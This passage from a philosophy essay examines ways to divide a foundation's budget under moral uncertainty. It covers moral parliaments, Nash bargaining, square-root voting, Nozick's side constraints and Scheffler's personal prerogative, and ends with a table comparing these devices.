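Philosophers have proposed several ways to reach a compromise between such views. Bostrom and Ord suggested a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates negotiate over what to do. On a property-rights approach, each theory is allotted a share of the resources, which can be traded, as in the example of the foundation's two managers. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied an approach based on bargaining theory.

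A standard rule in that theory, the Nash bargaining solution, chooses the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. Suppose the parties are two theories dividing $100 million, each theory's gain is proportional to the money it gets, and neither gets anything without an agreement. If one gets *x* million dollars, the product of *x* and 100 − *x* is largest when each gets $50 million. If one theory assigns its goal a million times more importance, the product becomes a million times larger for every possible division, so the equal division is still best. Large stakes alone therefore don't give a theory a larger share.

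The split does depend on what each side would get without an agreement. If the suffering side would keep $60 million when negotiation failed and the rest would go unspent, the same rule gives the suffering side $80 million and the arts $20 million. The trustees would have to justify that starting point, which may be as hard as justifying weights.

A delegate for strict lexical priority would also vote for anything the arts delegates wanted in return for one second less of agony, because nothing else matters to her as much. The arts delegates could gain a lot from such bargains, and so could the patients if she found enough of them.

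The result can also depend on how the trustees count theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes someone deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. She is 60% confident in utilitarianism, which favours diverting it, and 40% confident in deontology, which here favours doing nothing. If each theory's vote is the square root of its probability, diverting wins by about 0.77 to 0.63.

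Suppose she then notices that deontology has two equally likely versions, both of which favour doing nothing. Each version gets a vote of √0.2, or about 0.45, so doing nothing wins by 0.89 to 0.77, although she is no more confident in deontology than before. Dividing money in direct proportion to probability avoids this problem, but giving every goal an equal share does not. If the trustees had one budget for suffering and one for schools and the arts, they could raise the second goal's share from a half to two-thirds by listing schools and theatres separately.

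### Limits on means and on sacrifice

Someone can accept that preventing agony always produces the better outcome and still deny that people may do whatever it takes to bring that outcome about. Nozick called such limits on action side constraints, as opposed to goals to promote. A constraint against theft, for example, forbids the trustees to steal even if stealing once would prevent five other thefts.

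Constraints protect whatever the theatre already has a right to. If the theatre owns its building, the trustees may not seize the building and sell it to pay for morphine. If they have promised the theatre five years of funding, they may have to keep paying. But the theatre has no right to a new grant. If promises account for $30 million of the $100 million budget, a strict lexical ranking sends all of the other $70 million to preventing agony. The theatre then closes when its five years of funding end.

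Stroppa notes that most people who believe in rights still rank outcomes when nobody's rights are at stake. An insatiable first goal therefore still governs every choice that the constraints leave open. Constraints that forbid even a small chance of harm would also face the problems about risk that Huemer raised.

Barta objects that Nozick's solution would excuse a man who lets a girl drown in a shallow pond to avoid getting wet. He prefers a weaker rule, that people are sometimes, but not always, available for others to sacrifice. His objection works against anyone who thinks morality consists only of constraints. But a constraint limits what others may do to the man and leaves open how much he has to do for the girl.

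Samuel Scheffler proposed a personal prerogative, which limits what the first goal may take by letting people give their own interests extra weight when they decide what to do. Suppose an evening at the theatre is worth 1 unit to a woman, and giving away the price of her ticket would spare someone else 20 units of suffering. She still has to give the money away if she may multiply her own interests by 10, but she can go to the play if she may multiply them by 30.

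This kind of prerogative does not help against lexical priority. However large the multiplier, her evening stays in the second place of the pair, and any reduction in agony takes priority over it. She would need a different kind of limit, such as a rule that nobody has to give away more than a tenth of their income. If she earns $60,000, she has to give $6,000 and may spend the rest as she likes. Even someone who thinks that agony outranks everything can accept this limit, as long as she also thinks that people may sometimes choose the worse outcome. The patients whom the other $54,000 could have helped may then go without that help.

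The trustees can't claim a prerogative when they spend the foundation's money, because they would give up nothing of their own by spending it on morphine. But a donor can use her prerogative to help the theatre by giving the foundation $10 million on condition that it goes to the arts. If the trustees accept, their promise then protects the theatre.

### The four devices compared

The table shows whether each device answers each of the four complaints about an unstable mixture. Falling marginal value works with a weighted sum, and the other devices can work alongside a lexical ranking. The figures depend on the curves assumed earlier.

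| Device | Other goals get nothing | Their share shrinks as resources grow | A small change of weights reverses the allocation | Later priorities never apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency threshold | Answered only if the trustees can reach the threshold with money to spare | Answered: with a threshold of 99%, other goals can have 54% of $500 million and 77% of $1 billion | No weights to change, but raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9% moves $115 million | Answered for the next goal, if the threshold is within reach |
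| Falling marginal value | Answered once the budget is large enough, here above $265 million | Depends on how fast the first goal's returns fall | Answered: the allocation changes gradually | Does not arise in a weighted sum, but a ceiling under strict lexical priority leaves it unanswered |
| Fixed shares | Answered | Answered, though a goal may get more than it can use | Answered: a small change in the shares moves little money | Answered, since each goal has its own budget |
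| Side constraints and prerogatives | Answered only for what people own, have been promised or may keep | Not answered for money the trustees are free to spend | Not answered: the ranking stays as it was | Not answered for money the trustees are free to spend |
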